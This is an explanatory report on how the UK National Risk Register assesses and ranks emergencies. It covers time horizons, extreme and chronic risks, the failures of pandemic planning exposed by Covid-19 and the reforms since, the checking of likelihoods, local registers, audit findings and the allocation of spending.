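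The risks are hypothetical, so the result shows that their order can change, but not how often it would change in a real register. If every risk is steady and can recur, a longer horizon or a discount rate multiplies all the expected losses by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The horizon matters when some risks are growing and others are not.

Suppose one hazard causes 10 expected deaths every year, while a growing one causes two this year, three next year, and so on. Over one year the steady hazard ranks first, by 10 deaths to two. Over 50 years the growing hazard ranks first, by 1,325 to 500. With a 3% discount rate it still leads, by about 545 to 265. A higher discount rate or slower growth could put the steady hazard first again.

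Boyd and Wilson also complain that governments leave the largest risks off their lists. Each of the five national assessments they examined included few, if any, global catastrophic risks. Norway's had one sentence noting that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but it didn't cover the effects on the rest of the world.

Their case for including such risks does not depend on future generations. They counted only people alive today, used a horizon of one year, and still found that several threats to human survival had a higher expected death toll than all the risks that national assessments commonly include. The same arithmetic works for the UK. An event that would kill everyone in the country would match the 220 expected deaths of the chemical accident above if its chance over five years were 1 in 314,000, and the epidemic's 30,000 if its chance were 1 in 2,300.

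Whether any real threat is that likely is the point in dispute. But a government can't settle it by leaving the threat out.

### The case from extreme-risk researchers

British researchers made similar arguments directly to the government. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a short paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, asked the government to extend the period covered by its classified assessment "well beyond two years". The assessment then looked only two years ahead for every risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's director, wrote the paper with Toby Ord of Oxford and Angus Mercer, the head of CLTR.

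They gave an institutional reason as well as a statistical one. A short horizon contributes to what they called the "tyranny of the urgent", in which extreme risks get less attention than immediate problems, and interest rises after a disaster and then fades. They wanted departments to keep day-to-day responsibility, a chief risk officer to hold them to account, and an independent institute to audit both. On this view, a longer horizon would achieve little unless someone were also answerable for a danger that will probably not arrive during their time in office.

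They found support in a House of Lords committee, which had criticised the neglect of risks that were slow to emerge or unlikely within two years. After 12 interviews with civil servants, Sam Hilton told the same committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment did too little on risks that were hard to quantify or that combined low probability with high impact. Hilton was also affiliated with the Cambridge centre, so this criticism is not fully independent, but the interviews add a kind of evidence that the others lacked.

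After the 2023 register, CLTR welcomed the move to a five-year horizon for non-malicious risks but asked the government to assess chronic and extreme risks over 15–25 years. It also wanted the government to assess vulnerability alongside likelihood, including what protection already exists, how well it works and how fast a crisis would develop. This is particularly useful for extreme risks, because officials may have no good way to estimate the chance of a year without a normal harvest, but they can find out how long the country's food would last.

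The existing scales would be poorly suited to such risks even if officials accepted the highest estimates. The Cambridge paper cites Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) is as high as one in six over the next hundred years. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year and 0.9% over five years. On the British matrix it would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. That would put it in the same row as the loss of drinking water but two columns to the left, so many readers would take it for the smaller risk.

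The entry test has a similar flaw, because the minimum chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for non-malicious risks is the same whatever their size. In *Big bang, low bar*, an article about debates over artificial intelligence, Huw Price (2024) states that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. At the British threshold, an event that would kill 2,000 people has an expected loss of 0.02 deaths a year, and leaving it out is reasonable. At the same probability, an event that would kill all 69 million people in the country has an expected loss of 690 deaths a year.

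### Why planners keep the window short

A short window suits the decisions its users make. Hospitals, councils and water companies use the register to decide whether to buy generators, train staff or rewrite a continuity plan, and they will revisit those decisions within a few years. A 20-year probability would not help them much, and it would need a new scale. A risk with a 5–25% chance over five years has a 19–68% chance over 20, so on the current scale most of the risks in the fourth column would move into the fifth, where officials could no longer tell them apart.

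That is a reason to keep the five-year figure, but it doesn't rule out adding another. The government's older security assessment looked both 5 and 20 years ahead, so officials have used two time horizons before.

A harder objection is that nobody knows the long-range probabilities. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, gives three reasons: some events are so rare that there is little evidence, some have no precedent, so estimates depend on experts' subjective judgement, and some involve several interacting dangers. Even Ord offers the one-in-six figure as a guide to the order of magnitude. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) calls on researchers to think more critically about their methods and consult experts in a more structured way. *Democratising Risk* adds a political worry, that people who study extinction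 may build their own values into analyses that affect others who don't share them. It is also unclear how to compare risks backed by very different amounts of evidence.

These criticisms count against treating one in six as if it were a flood frequency, but less against listing the risk with a wide range, because national assessments already include weak numbers. Boyd and Wilson give the example of a very severe solar storm. The Swiss put its annual chance at 1 in 80 in 2015 and, after a new mathematical analysis, at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. On the British scale, that revision would lower the storm's five-year chance from 6% to 0.3% and its score from 4 to 2. Later evidence from tree rings suggested that large storms might be more common after all, but officials kept solar storms in their assessments despite the uncertainty.

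The government says in its defence that it plans for consequences that many risks share. In 2026 it pointed to national stockpiles and expert response teams that can help in any emergency. This is a good answer to the criticism that the register omits some causes.

A stockpile covers unlisted causes only up to the size of disaster that its planners had in mind. The 2026 guide says that a very large or long water outage might overwhelm the standard response, and that officials might then have to consider moving people to places with water. If officials remove extreme versions of a risk before scoring it, and the scale then gives all the remaining catastrophes the same impact score, they can't use the matrix to work out how large the stockpile should be.

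### What the Chronic Risks Analysis does instead

The UK government covered slow-moving dangers in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published on 8 July 2025. It called this its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science. The analysis lists 26 risks under seven themes: security; technology and cyber security; geopolitical; environmental; societal; biosecurity; and economic. It has chapters on 25 of them. The remaining risk, the effects of end-to-end encryption (which lets only the sender and receiver read a message), was still under review.

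The document gives no likelihood or impact scores. The UK government argues that conventional probability assessments are less effective for problems that are continuous and spread through many systems. A chance "at least once in five years" is indeed a strange thing to ask about organised crime, which happens every day. The analysts used a method with three parts:

- They gathered evidence on the current state of each risk and had experts from government and universities challenge it.
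- They used existing government scenarios, or held workshops where none existed, to explore how the risk might develop. This is foresight work, which aims to describe several possible futures without predicting which will happen.
- They mapped which chronic and acute risks affect one another.

Each chapter has the same structure. The one on terrorism defines the term and reports recent evidence, including nine attacks between 2018 and 2023 that killed six people. It lists some vulnerabilities and countermeasures. It also separates short-term trends, such as more attackers acting alone, from longer-term uncertainties, such as how easier access to technology might change attackers' methods. A diagram links terrorism to other risks, including state threats, disinformation and biological attacks.

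The document also has instructions for a workshop. Participants choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine to affect their organisation. They keep the most challenging scenario and follow its consequences in stages, from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. Then they decide what to change, continue and close down. The instructions recommend beginning with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. Departments working on the register, by contrast, have to discard highly unlikely versions of a risk before they start.

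This repairs several of the faults above by including slow harms, extending the view to decades and making planners think about combinations of risks. It is now also formally linked to the register. In October 2025, Jarvis said policymakers were "encouraged" to consider how chronic risks might affect acute ones. According to the 2026 guide, the departments that own risks must now show at every update that they have done so. Even so, climate change can alter a flood score only if its effect appears within five years.

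The analysis does compare the risks in one way, by counting their connections. Challenges to international institutions directly affect the most other risks and vulnerabilities, while state threats have the most connections overall, including effects on 11 acute risks. The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it, so the analysts conclude that it needs its own measures.

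The number of connections a risk has is a poor measure of its importance, because a link that might cause a few deaths counts the same as one that might cause thousands. The totals also depend on how the analysts divided the subject into entries. Biosecurity has six, including separate ones for animal diseases, plant pests and food poisoning, while climate change has one. If the analysts had merged the six, every risk that affects several of them would have had fewer connections.

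### What readers can no longer compare

Antimicrobial resistance shows the problem with having two documents that use different methods. In the 2023 register, the government estimated that resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. At that rate, it would almost certainly kill 38,000 people over five years. The pandemic scenario has a 5–25% chance of occurring over the same period and would kill about 860,000 people without countermeasures, so its expected toll is between 43,000 and 215,000 deaths. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the pandemic's expected toll is at most about six times that of resistance, and possibly almost the same.

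The matrix doesn't show this. On the register's own scales, resistance would score 5 for both likelihood and impact, putting it in the top right corner, higher than any of the 73 points in 2026. Officials removed it because it needs a different kind of response, which is a good reason to plan for it separately but not to stop estimating its size in deaths and pounds. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* often gives such estimates anyway. It puts the cost of organised crime at £47 billion a year, well inside the top British band.

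Such figures are hard to compare because nobody has put them on a common basis. The chapter on fraud and illicit finance highlights a figure of £87.9 billion a year for money laundered in the UK, while the text beside it gives the likely amount as hundreds of billions. Assessors scoring the risk would have had to choose one figure or print the range.

Both documents also still lack a proper place for sudden catastrophes that are unlikely in any five-year period but quite likely over a lifetime or two. New Zealand has a similar gap. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, Boyd and Wilson (2026) praised their government's latest document on hazards but noted that it still covered only selected hazards.

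In 2023, for example, the British register rated a volcanic eruption as moderate, with a 5–25% chance. Boyd and Wilson point out that the assessment doesn't mention the 1 in 625 annual chance of a much larger eruption elsewhere in the world, like that of Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which could devastate harvests globally. That is a chance of about 0.8% over five years and 15% over a century. Such an eruption would be too sudden for the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and on the matrix it would appear near the left-hand edge. A minister choosing between emergency food reserves and research into new antibiotics would need estimates of the expected harm from such eruptions and from antibiotic resistance over the same period, but the government publishes neither.

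## What did Covid-19 show about the UK register, and what changed afterwards?

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. They were right to rank a pandemic highest, but they prepared for influenza and expected any other new disease to cause only a small outbreak. In 2020 a new coronavirus caused an enormous pandemic. The government has since reformed much of the assessment, but it still scores only one scenario for each risk.

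### The two disease scenarios

The classified assessments before 2020 had only two scenarios for human infectious disease. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which came out in July 2024, gives the figures:

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
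|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The public figures in the 2017 register were slightly different. According to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the Cabinet Office expected 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and up to 100 from an emerging disease. It scored both 4 out of 5 for likelihood. It is unclear why the public maximum for an emerging disease was lower than the entire range in the previous year's classified assessment.

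By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths caused by Covid-19. The opening speaker in a Lords debate in January 2023 put the toll at about 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). That is about a quarter of the deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario and more than 1,000 times the deaths in the emerging disease scenario.

The influenza figure was not necessarily too high. Officials had assumed that nobody would take countermeasures, whereas the actual Covid-19 toll reflected lockdowns and a vaccination campaign. For the emerging disease, they had assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The 2019 assessment therefore compared influenza without any response to an emerging disease after a successful one, so two equally dangerous viruses would have looked very different. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials did not always state which assumption they had made.

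### How one scenario narrowed the planning

The small scenario came from SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003. In February 2013 a government advisory committee on dangerous pathogens described a new outbreak of this general kind as likely, but said it could not yet give any further estimate of likelihood or impact. The health department nevertheless based its scenario on SARS data alone and forecast 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called this a significant error because it implied to planners that a disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

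The rule against listing several risks with very similar consequences made it easier to leave out a coronavirus pandemic. Both it and an influenza pandemic would fill hospitals and keep millions of people off work, so it seemed reasonable to let influenza represent both. But risks with similar consequences can need different measures. Planners expected influenza to spread whatever they did, so they gave little thought to the laboratories, staff and technology needed to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected.

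Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach at the inquiry. She said that no government could plan for everything, that the system relied on adapting its capabilities to events, and that the secretariat did not have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Workload is a weak objection to writing one more scenario for the risk that officials had ranked first for 15 years, though it is a fair objection to writing extra scenarios for every risk, since three for each of the 95 entries in the 2026 register would mean 285 assessments.

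Several departments argued that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The inquiry rejected this because two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already shown the danger. In Exercise Alice in 2016, officials had even rehearsed for a large outbreak of MERS in Britain and drawn lessons about quarantine, protective equipment and community testing.

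The inquiry accepted that experts across the Western world had regarded influenza as the greatest threat, and it still regards influenza as the greatest pandemic risk. Covid-19 therefore does not show that the old ranking was irrational. The failure was that nobody asked what would happen if a less familiar type of disease caused an outbreak as large as an influenza pandemic.

The assessments were also falsely reassuring. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in them that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for UK-wide plans for SARS or similar diseases, the government produced none. The inquiry received only interim plans by two public health agencies and is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

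### Prevention, connected risks and vulnerable people

The inquiry also concluded that planners had treated the deaths in the influenza scenario as inevitable. They prepared to cope with mass illness but not to prevent it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, accepted that the government had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a practical plan in case all else failed. An estimate that assumes no countermeasures helps with making such a plan and shows how much is at stake. To decide which countermeasures to build, ministers also need estimates of the harm that would remain with each one.

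Officials had known about this weakness for years. In October 2013, the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister in a letter that departments used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but unevenly to prevent them. He raised the issue twice more in 2014. In March 2017, the board overseeing the next assessment discussed prevention, but its members worried that covering it would make the document less agile.

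Officials also mostly assessed emergencies one at a time. The 2019 method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released distinguishes linked risks, where one event causes another or both have the same cause, from compound risks, where one event makes another worse. For example, a severe storm can cause a river flood, and heavy snow makes a fuel shortage more harmful. Departments listed these connections beside each risk, but the Cabinet Office did not score the combinations. In July 2019, Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, warned Hammond that the method did not capture combined risks well enough. Hammond agreed to explore the problem, but the pandemic began a few months later.

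In a pandemic, one of the most important connections is with the government's own response. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. In April 2022, a government board on pandemic diseases noted that officials still lacked a full assessment of the risks of such measures. If a scenario covers only the disease, ministers cannot use it to compare the harm a lockdown would prevent with the harm it would cause.

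Vulnerability also affects the size of the harm, because the same virus kills more people in a less healthy population. The 2019 influenza assessment had only a short section on vulnerable groups, and most emergency plans either did not define them or considered only medical conditions. The 2018 Scottish assessment replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones but did not adequately analyse how Scotland's population differed, so it could not show whether poor health or poverty would make an emergency worse there.

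The inquiry's last major criticism was that the assessment had too little connection with strategy. It proposed that officials identify a risk, build the capabilities to deal with it, and then recalculate the risk using the capabilities they actually have. For example, a country that can test and trace at scale should expect fewer deaths, and its assessment should show this.

This would make the scores more useful, but it would also give departments another way to overstate their preparedness. According to the scores in the Welsh government's risk register, its ability to limit the impact of a pandemic had improved. The government's most senior official later admitted to the inquiry that the entries had probably given "some inappropriate assurance". If officials lower a risk score because a capability exists, someone outside the department needs to test that capability.

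### What two earlier reviews recommended

Two reviews had reached many of the same conclusions before the inquiry. A House of Lords committee began work in October 2020, heard from 85 witnesses, read a sensitive version of the assessment and reported in December 2021. The Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021 to examine the 2019 method. The academy delivered its findings that September, and a public version appeared in April 2023, according to the University of Sheffield (2023).

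The House of Lords committee wanted a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment" that would tell readers what to do about each risk. Its main proposals were to:

- present several scenarios where a risk could take different forms;
- assess risks over five years, with annual updates and an additional 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks;
- add a second matrix that compares impact with vulnerability;
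- include scenarios in which one failure causes others, based on models of infrastructure;
- publish the sensitive version except where this would directly endanger national security.

Evidence from Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, helps to explain the interest in infrastructure. In one study, 40% of simulated failures of the electricity system caused failures elsewhere. In another, 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. Counting only the homes at risk of flooding would therefore miss most of the households that a flood could affect.

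John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, also told the committee that officials averaged the impact scores across the different dimensions of harm, and that the result was not meaningful. If they used a plain average then, they have probably changed the rule since, judging by the 2025 scores.

The committee complained that the assessment was too long and grew with every edition, but it also wanted several scenarios for each risk, chains of failures and a second matrix, which would all make the document longer. It hoped to solve this with an interactive website, which would make the document easier to search but would not reduce the work of writing it.

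The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* lists 13 recommendations. Like the committee, the academy wanted a range of scenarios, a study of how risks depend on each other and more outside experts. It also proposed assessing chronic risks separately and basing how often each risk is reviewed on how fast it changes. Its most radical idea was to replace likelihood with preparedness, so that the matrix would show how much harm a risk could do and how ready the country was for it. The academy suggested trying this first on several versions of a single risk.

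The academy also found that officials using the 2019 method assumed that general capabilities built for the reasonable worst case would work for milder, more likely versions of a risk. The plan for the influenza scenario did not provide enough of the testing and tracing that Covid-19, a different disease, required, even though Covid-19 killed far fewer people than in that scenario.

Both the academy and the inquiry wanted likelihood to have less influence on priorities, because officials often cannot estimate it with confidence. Covid-19 is weak evidence for that change, because the 2017 register gave influenza and emerging diseases the same likelihood score. Emerging diseases looked much less serious because the register underestimated their impact. Neither body proposed ignoring likelihood altogether, which would make it hard for a government to divide money between rare and common disasters.

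### Which reforms have happened?

In March 2022, in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report. The inquiry then made its own recommendations in 2024, including an assessment that no longer relied on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. The UK Government (2025) described its progress in an update of 8 July 2025, and the Cabinet Office added some newer details in July 2026. The main reforms stand as follows:

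| Reform | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Five-year period for non-malicious risks | In place since 2023 |
| Continuous reassessment | In place; the January 2025 register was the first to use it |
| Outside expert panels | Five of eight in place by July 2025; independent chairs by July 2026 |
| Several scenarios for each risk | Still one per risk in July 2026; a review of the method was due to begin in late 2025 |
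| Analysis of connected risks | Software available to Cabinet Office teams and in testing for other departments in July 2025 |
| Impact compared with preparedness | Work on a pilot with the academy under way in July 2025 |
| Independent statutory body to examine preparedness | Rejected |

The government has mostly completed the reforms to when officials assess risks and who checks their work, but it has made less progress on the reforms to what they assess. The five-year period covers only part of what the Lords committee wanted, because unlikely disasters still have no 15-year score and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* gives no scores.

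Continuous reassessment lets officials correct a bad score sooner, but it could also let departments postpone difficult work. Gideon Henderson, then the environment department's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that officials should watch risks continuously but still needed regular deadlines to make them stop and look at the evidence.

The expert panels cover subjects such as human welfare, essential services and behavioural science, and by July 2025 the government had also recruited economists and specialists on vulnerable people. It said that the new panels and existing scrutiny by bodies such as the National Audit Office were enough, and that it did not need the independent statutory body that the inquiry had recommended. It also planned for separate panels, each with a chair from outside government, to start examining preparations for the largest emergencies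 in April 2026 and to publish their conclusions. These panels could provide much of the criticism that a statutory body would, but the government convenes them itself, so a later government could end them more easily than it could abolish a body created by law.

The failure to adopt several scenarios matters most, because the inquiry's first criticism was the reliance on a single scenario. Officials did replace the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario in 2022. The register still has a separate entry for an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease, which the government rates as significant in the 2026 matrix, one level below the pandemic.

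But the general pandemic scenario keeps the main figures from the 2019 influenza scenario, in which half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died. Officials now consider more kinds of disease, but they still describe only one level of severity. Planners cannot tell from this scenario how the response should differ for a virus that infects fewer people but kills a fifth of them, or one that mainly kills children.

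### Volcanic ash and a faulty software update

A volcanic eruption had already revealed a gap in the register before Covid-19. In April 2010, Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland began an eruption that sent ash across Europe. Over about a week, authorities closed 300 airports in 12 countries, which affected seven million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 register nor the 2010 edition, published the month before the eruption, mentioned volcanoes.

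Iceland's volcanoes erupt often, so the risk was foreseeable, but Beddington, then the chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that nobody had thought about it. The government later added volcanic eruptions to its list, but the committee noted that in 2020 the list's coverage of them still concentrated on Iceland. As with SARS, officials assumed the next event would resemble the most recent one.

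Similarly, the register added an entry for "digital resilience failure" after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, but only in July 2026, one edition after the January 2025 register. Continuous reassessment did not make this addition especially quick, although officials may have used the two years to study what had gone wrong.

A list that grows mainly by adding each new disaster will be best at describing emergencies that have already happened, although it is sensible to learn from them. These examples also give an incomplete picture of the register's record, because critics pick the events that officials missed. Storms, floods and terrorist attacks that were already on the list attract less comment when they happen. A fair test would count all the entries, including those for emergencies that never happened.

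### Has anyone checked the likelihoods?

The Lords committee, the academy and the inquiry judged the assessment mainly by its method and by what happened in the pandemic. It is unclear whether anyone has systematically compared the likelihoods in past registers with later events. Such a comparison would be worthwhile, but it could reveal only very large errors.

The likelihood score for a pandemic is uncertain because pandemics are rare. In 2018, a senior health official told Matt Hancock, the new health secretary, that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That is 14% over five years, which fits a likelihood score of 4. But if pandemics occur independently at a constant average rate, three in a century is consistent with any true rate from about 0.6% to 8.8% a year (the 95% confidence interval). Over five years, the chance would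 be about 3% to 35%, so the correct score could be 3, 4 or 5.

Adding Covid-19 and the 2009 swine flu pandemic barely changes the estimate. There were then five pandemics in the 125 years from 1901 to 2025, or a 4% chance a year. The five-year chance rises to 18%, and the score is still 4.

The briefing also combined the 3% chance of any pandemic, however mild, with the 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which would be right only if every pandemic were as bad as that scenario. The chance of that worst case must be lower than 3%.

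Checking many risks together gives more data, but five years of it can still be too little to show whether the scores are right. Suppose a register has 30 independent entries, each with a 3% chance of happening over five years. Officials should expect about one of them to happen, and there is a 94% chance that no more than two will. If officials had underestimated every risk by half, and the true chance of each were 6%, there would still be a 73% chance of no more than two.

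An analyst would need about 260 independent forecasts to distinguish 3% from 6% with an 80% chance of detecting the error and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Thirty entries would take more than 40 years to produce that many. By then the scenarios, the assessment period and probably the country's exposure to the risks would have changed several times.

The analyst would also have to decide what counts as a correct forecast. Covid-19 was not influenza, and it was much worse than the emerging disease scenario. An analyst who required a close match would say that neither scenario had happened, but a more lenient one might count the influenza scenario. The same problem arises with ordinary emergencies. The Cabinet Office's list of events from the past year includes an attack on a Manchester synagogue, three damaging storms, and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship from which more than 20 British nationals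 had to be evacuated. All resemble entries in the register, but a smaller event does not show that a department gave the right likelihood for its reasonable worst case.

Some predictions are so broad that they are almost certain to come true. In 2018, the government said that the UK could expect at least one major hazard in every five-year period, and named pandemic influenza, a national blackout and severe flooding as the most serious. A pandemic began within two years, but the statement would have been true of nearly any five years if enough kinds of emergency counted. Prevention, on the other hand, can make an accurate forecast look too high, as when the police stop an attack that analysts considered likely.

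Officials could learn more by testing forecasts of smaller, more frequent events. The Royal Academy of Engineering points out that historical data work well for fairly common events such as floods and poorly for rare ones such as influenza pandemics. A department could predict how many floods of several sizes would occur over the next five years, then compare its predictions with the results. Repeated mistakes would be a reason to distrust its estimate for an extreme flood, though good forecasts of moderate floods would not prove that estimate right.

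Impact estimates are easier to check, because even a modest emergency shows which services fail first and how long repairs take. After a local water outage, for example, officials could compare how many hospitals lost their supply with how many they had expected, and find errors in their assumptions about backup water before a national disaster.

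## Do registers change what governments prepare for and spend?

The British register clearly affects what officials plan for and rehearse. Its effect on budgets is much harder to see, and auditors have found more progress in describing risks than in using that work to make decisions. Water failure, which rose furthest in the 2026 matrix, is a good hazard to follow from the national assessment down to a single county.

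### From a register entry to a water tanker

The lead department for a risk has to make sure that someone has planned for the emergency, the response and the recovery. The environment department leads on water, and it can work from the government's common planning figures, the National Resilience Planning Assumptions. The useful figures would be how many people lose their supply and for how long, and one arrangement for tankers and bottled water could then cover both a burst main and a cyber attack.

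Officials then use the National Capabilities Assessment to check whether the country could cope, comparing its preparedness with the planning assumptions across 23 response capabilities. In 2026, for the first time, they set up a dedicated "red team" to challenge the results. The Cabinet Office reported in July that the government was addressing the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal and the Cabinet Office did not describe the findings.

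A separate assessment covers the local resilience forums. It began in September 2024 with a pilot on evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination. Three more rounds in 2025 and 2026 covered water supply, flooding, fuel, telecoms, excess deaths and several other subjects. They helped departments find gaps between national and local plans.

Exercises are a tougher test because people have to use the plans. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, ran over three main days and involved government departments, the devolved governments and local forums. Officials also used it to try out a tool that estimates how many people an emergency would affect disproportionately. The early findings went into a pandemic strategy published in March 2026. Planners clearly rehearsed a risk from the register and then changed their plans, but they were also responding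 to a recent pandemic and a public inquiry that had demanded improvements.

The last step is to buy things and train people. In its 2026 guide, the UK government mentions national stockpiles and expert response teams but gives no size or cost for either. According to the Cabinet Office's progress report, five local areas share £3.5 million in 2026/27 to strengthen the leadership of their forums, and civil society groups in England will get up to £2.5 million between October 2026 and March 2029. The Cabinet Office doesn't link either sum to any risk's position in the matrix.

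The progress report, published on the same day as the register that moved water failure into the top row, announced strategies for energy, transport and cyber security but none for water. The omission is weak evidence that a higher score doesn't bring more money, because the score was new and water companies pay for most pipes and treatment works through customers' bills. Budgets over the next few years will be a better test.

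### The same hazard in Staffordshire

The Staffordshire Resilience Forum finished its local matrix on 14 April 2026, three months before the new national edition. It has 64 entries. Some have the same scores as in the national matrix, but others differ a great deal:

| Risk | Staffordshire, April 2026 | National matrix, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Impact 5, likelihood 5–25% | Impact 5, likelihood 5–25% |
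| River flooding | Impact 4, likelihood 1–5% | Impact 4, likelihood 1–5% |
| Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places | Impact 3, likelihood over 25% | Impact 4, likelihood over 25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | Impact 3, likelihood over 25% | Impact 4, likelihood 1–5% |
| Loss of drinking water | Impact 1, likelihood 0.2–1% | Impact 5, likelihood 5–25% |

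The date of Staffordshire's list explains this better than local geography does. The list's scores for water and terrorism fit the national register of January 2025, in which water failure was still a minor risk and terrorist attacks had a moderate impact. The score for a nuclear crisis abroad probably came from older national work too, since a county partnership is unlikely to have its own information about one. Geography explains why the list has no coastal flooding, since Staffordshire has no coast, but it explains very little else, since residents there need drinking water as much as anyone.

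Departments update the classified assessment on a rolling basis and forums receive it, so Staffordshire's planners may have been able to see the new water score before the public did. It is unclear whether officials had changed the score by April. Faster reassessment by central government helps a county only once the county updates its own register.

The 2026 guide states that every local register in England treats water supply interruptions as a high priority. Yet in Staffordshire's matrix, water failure was one of only six entries in the lowest impact row. Either the guide's statement was too broad or the forum sets its priorities partly by something other than the matrix. The second is quite possible, because officials included water supply in their assessment of local forums' capabilities, which began well before the published impact score rose from 1 to 5.

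### What auditors have found

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, has looked at several risks on the register. Its *Confessions of a risk manager* summarises its work on Covid-19. The auditors found weaknesses in how the government managed whole-system risks, which affect many parts of government and society at once. They also found that officials had not fully implemented lessons that would have helped them prepare. Pandemic influenza was already at the top of the government's list, so a high rank did not ensure that officials acted on those lessons.

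When the National Audit Office published *Government resilience* (2023), eight of the 89 risks on the register were extreme weather risks. The auditors studied droughts, surface-water flooding, storms and high temperatures, and concluded that the government was still underprepared for such events, although it had dedicated arrangements for responding to them. The problem will grow, since by 2050 each summer is expected to have a 50% chance of being as hot as 2018's, which was the joint-hottest on record.

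In March 2026 the auditors found that "roles and responsibilities for managing the risk" of severe space weather "remain unclear", according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, and that the government had not set clear outcomes. The Met Office, the national weather service, had developed specialist forecasts with the electricity industry, but other industries struggled to interpret the technical information. Giving each risk a lead department is meant to make someone accountable, but this had not fully worked for space weather. The Cabinet Office planned to publish clearer expectations for lead departments in autumn 2026.

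The broadest audit is *Risk management in government: improving capability and decision-making*, which the National Audit Office published on 18 November 2026. It covers fraud and failing projects as well as emergencies. The office found that many government bodies had improved their risk management, but mostly in their tools, frameworks and processes. Bodies varied significantly in how far they used risk management to make decisions, and in how well they handled risks that crossed organisational boundaries. The UK government's guidance for public bodies, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, already calls for risk management to be an integral part of planning and decision-making, so the remaining problem is getting people to follow it.

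These audits are good evidence of weak follow-through, but they can't show what would have happened without a register. Preparations for space weather, for example, might have been even worse. The November audit also did not assess whether government spending on risk management was good value for money overall.

A list can also give officials a false sense of progress. They can show that a register exists much more easily than they can show that fewer people would die in the next emergency. RUSI (2021), a defence think tank, warned that the main trap of a risk register is to assume that ranking threats by likelihood is a step towards managing them. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, an official cited the register among the activities that showed "good progress".

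### Why the largest risk may not be the best use of money

A department could not set its budget from the register alone, because the matrix doesn't show how much an extra pound of spending would reduce each risk. Officials would need to estimate the expected loss with and without each measure, then divide the difference by the measure's cost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government has £60 million to divide between preparing for an epidemic and preparing for a heatwave. Each hazard has a 10% chance of happening within five years. The epidemic would kill 20,000 people and the heatwave 900, so the expected deaths are 2,000 and 90. The epidemic would be one row above the heatwave on the British matrix.

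The first £20 million for the heatwave would pay for alerts and visits to frail people who live alone, which would prevent 40% of the deaths. A second £20 million would pay for cooling in care homes and prevent 20% of the remaining deaths, and a third would prevent 10% of the deaths that remained after that. For the epidemic, each £20 million would add protective equipment to a stockpile and prevent 1% of the 2,000 deaths originally expected.

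| Spending on one hazard | Expected deaths prevented, heatwave | Expected deaths prevented, epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| First £20 million | 36 | 20 |
| Second £20 million | 11 | 20 |
| Third £20 million | 4 | 20 |

The first £20 million would prevent more deaths if the government spent it on the heatwave, although the heatwave's expected death toll is less than a twentieth of the epidemic's. Beyond that, spending on the epidemic would prevent more. Splitting the budget this way would prevent 76 expected deaths, compared with 60 if all the money went to the epidemic and 51 if it all went to the heatwave.

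The size of a risk still matters, because reducing a large risk by a small percentage can do a lot of good. Preventing 1% of the epidemic's expected deaths saves as many lives as preventing 22% of the heatwave's. A high rank is therefore a good reason to look hard for useful measures, but there may not be any cheap ones.

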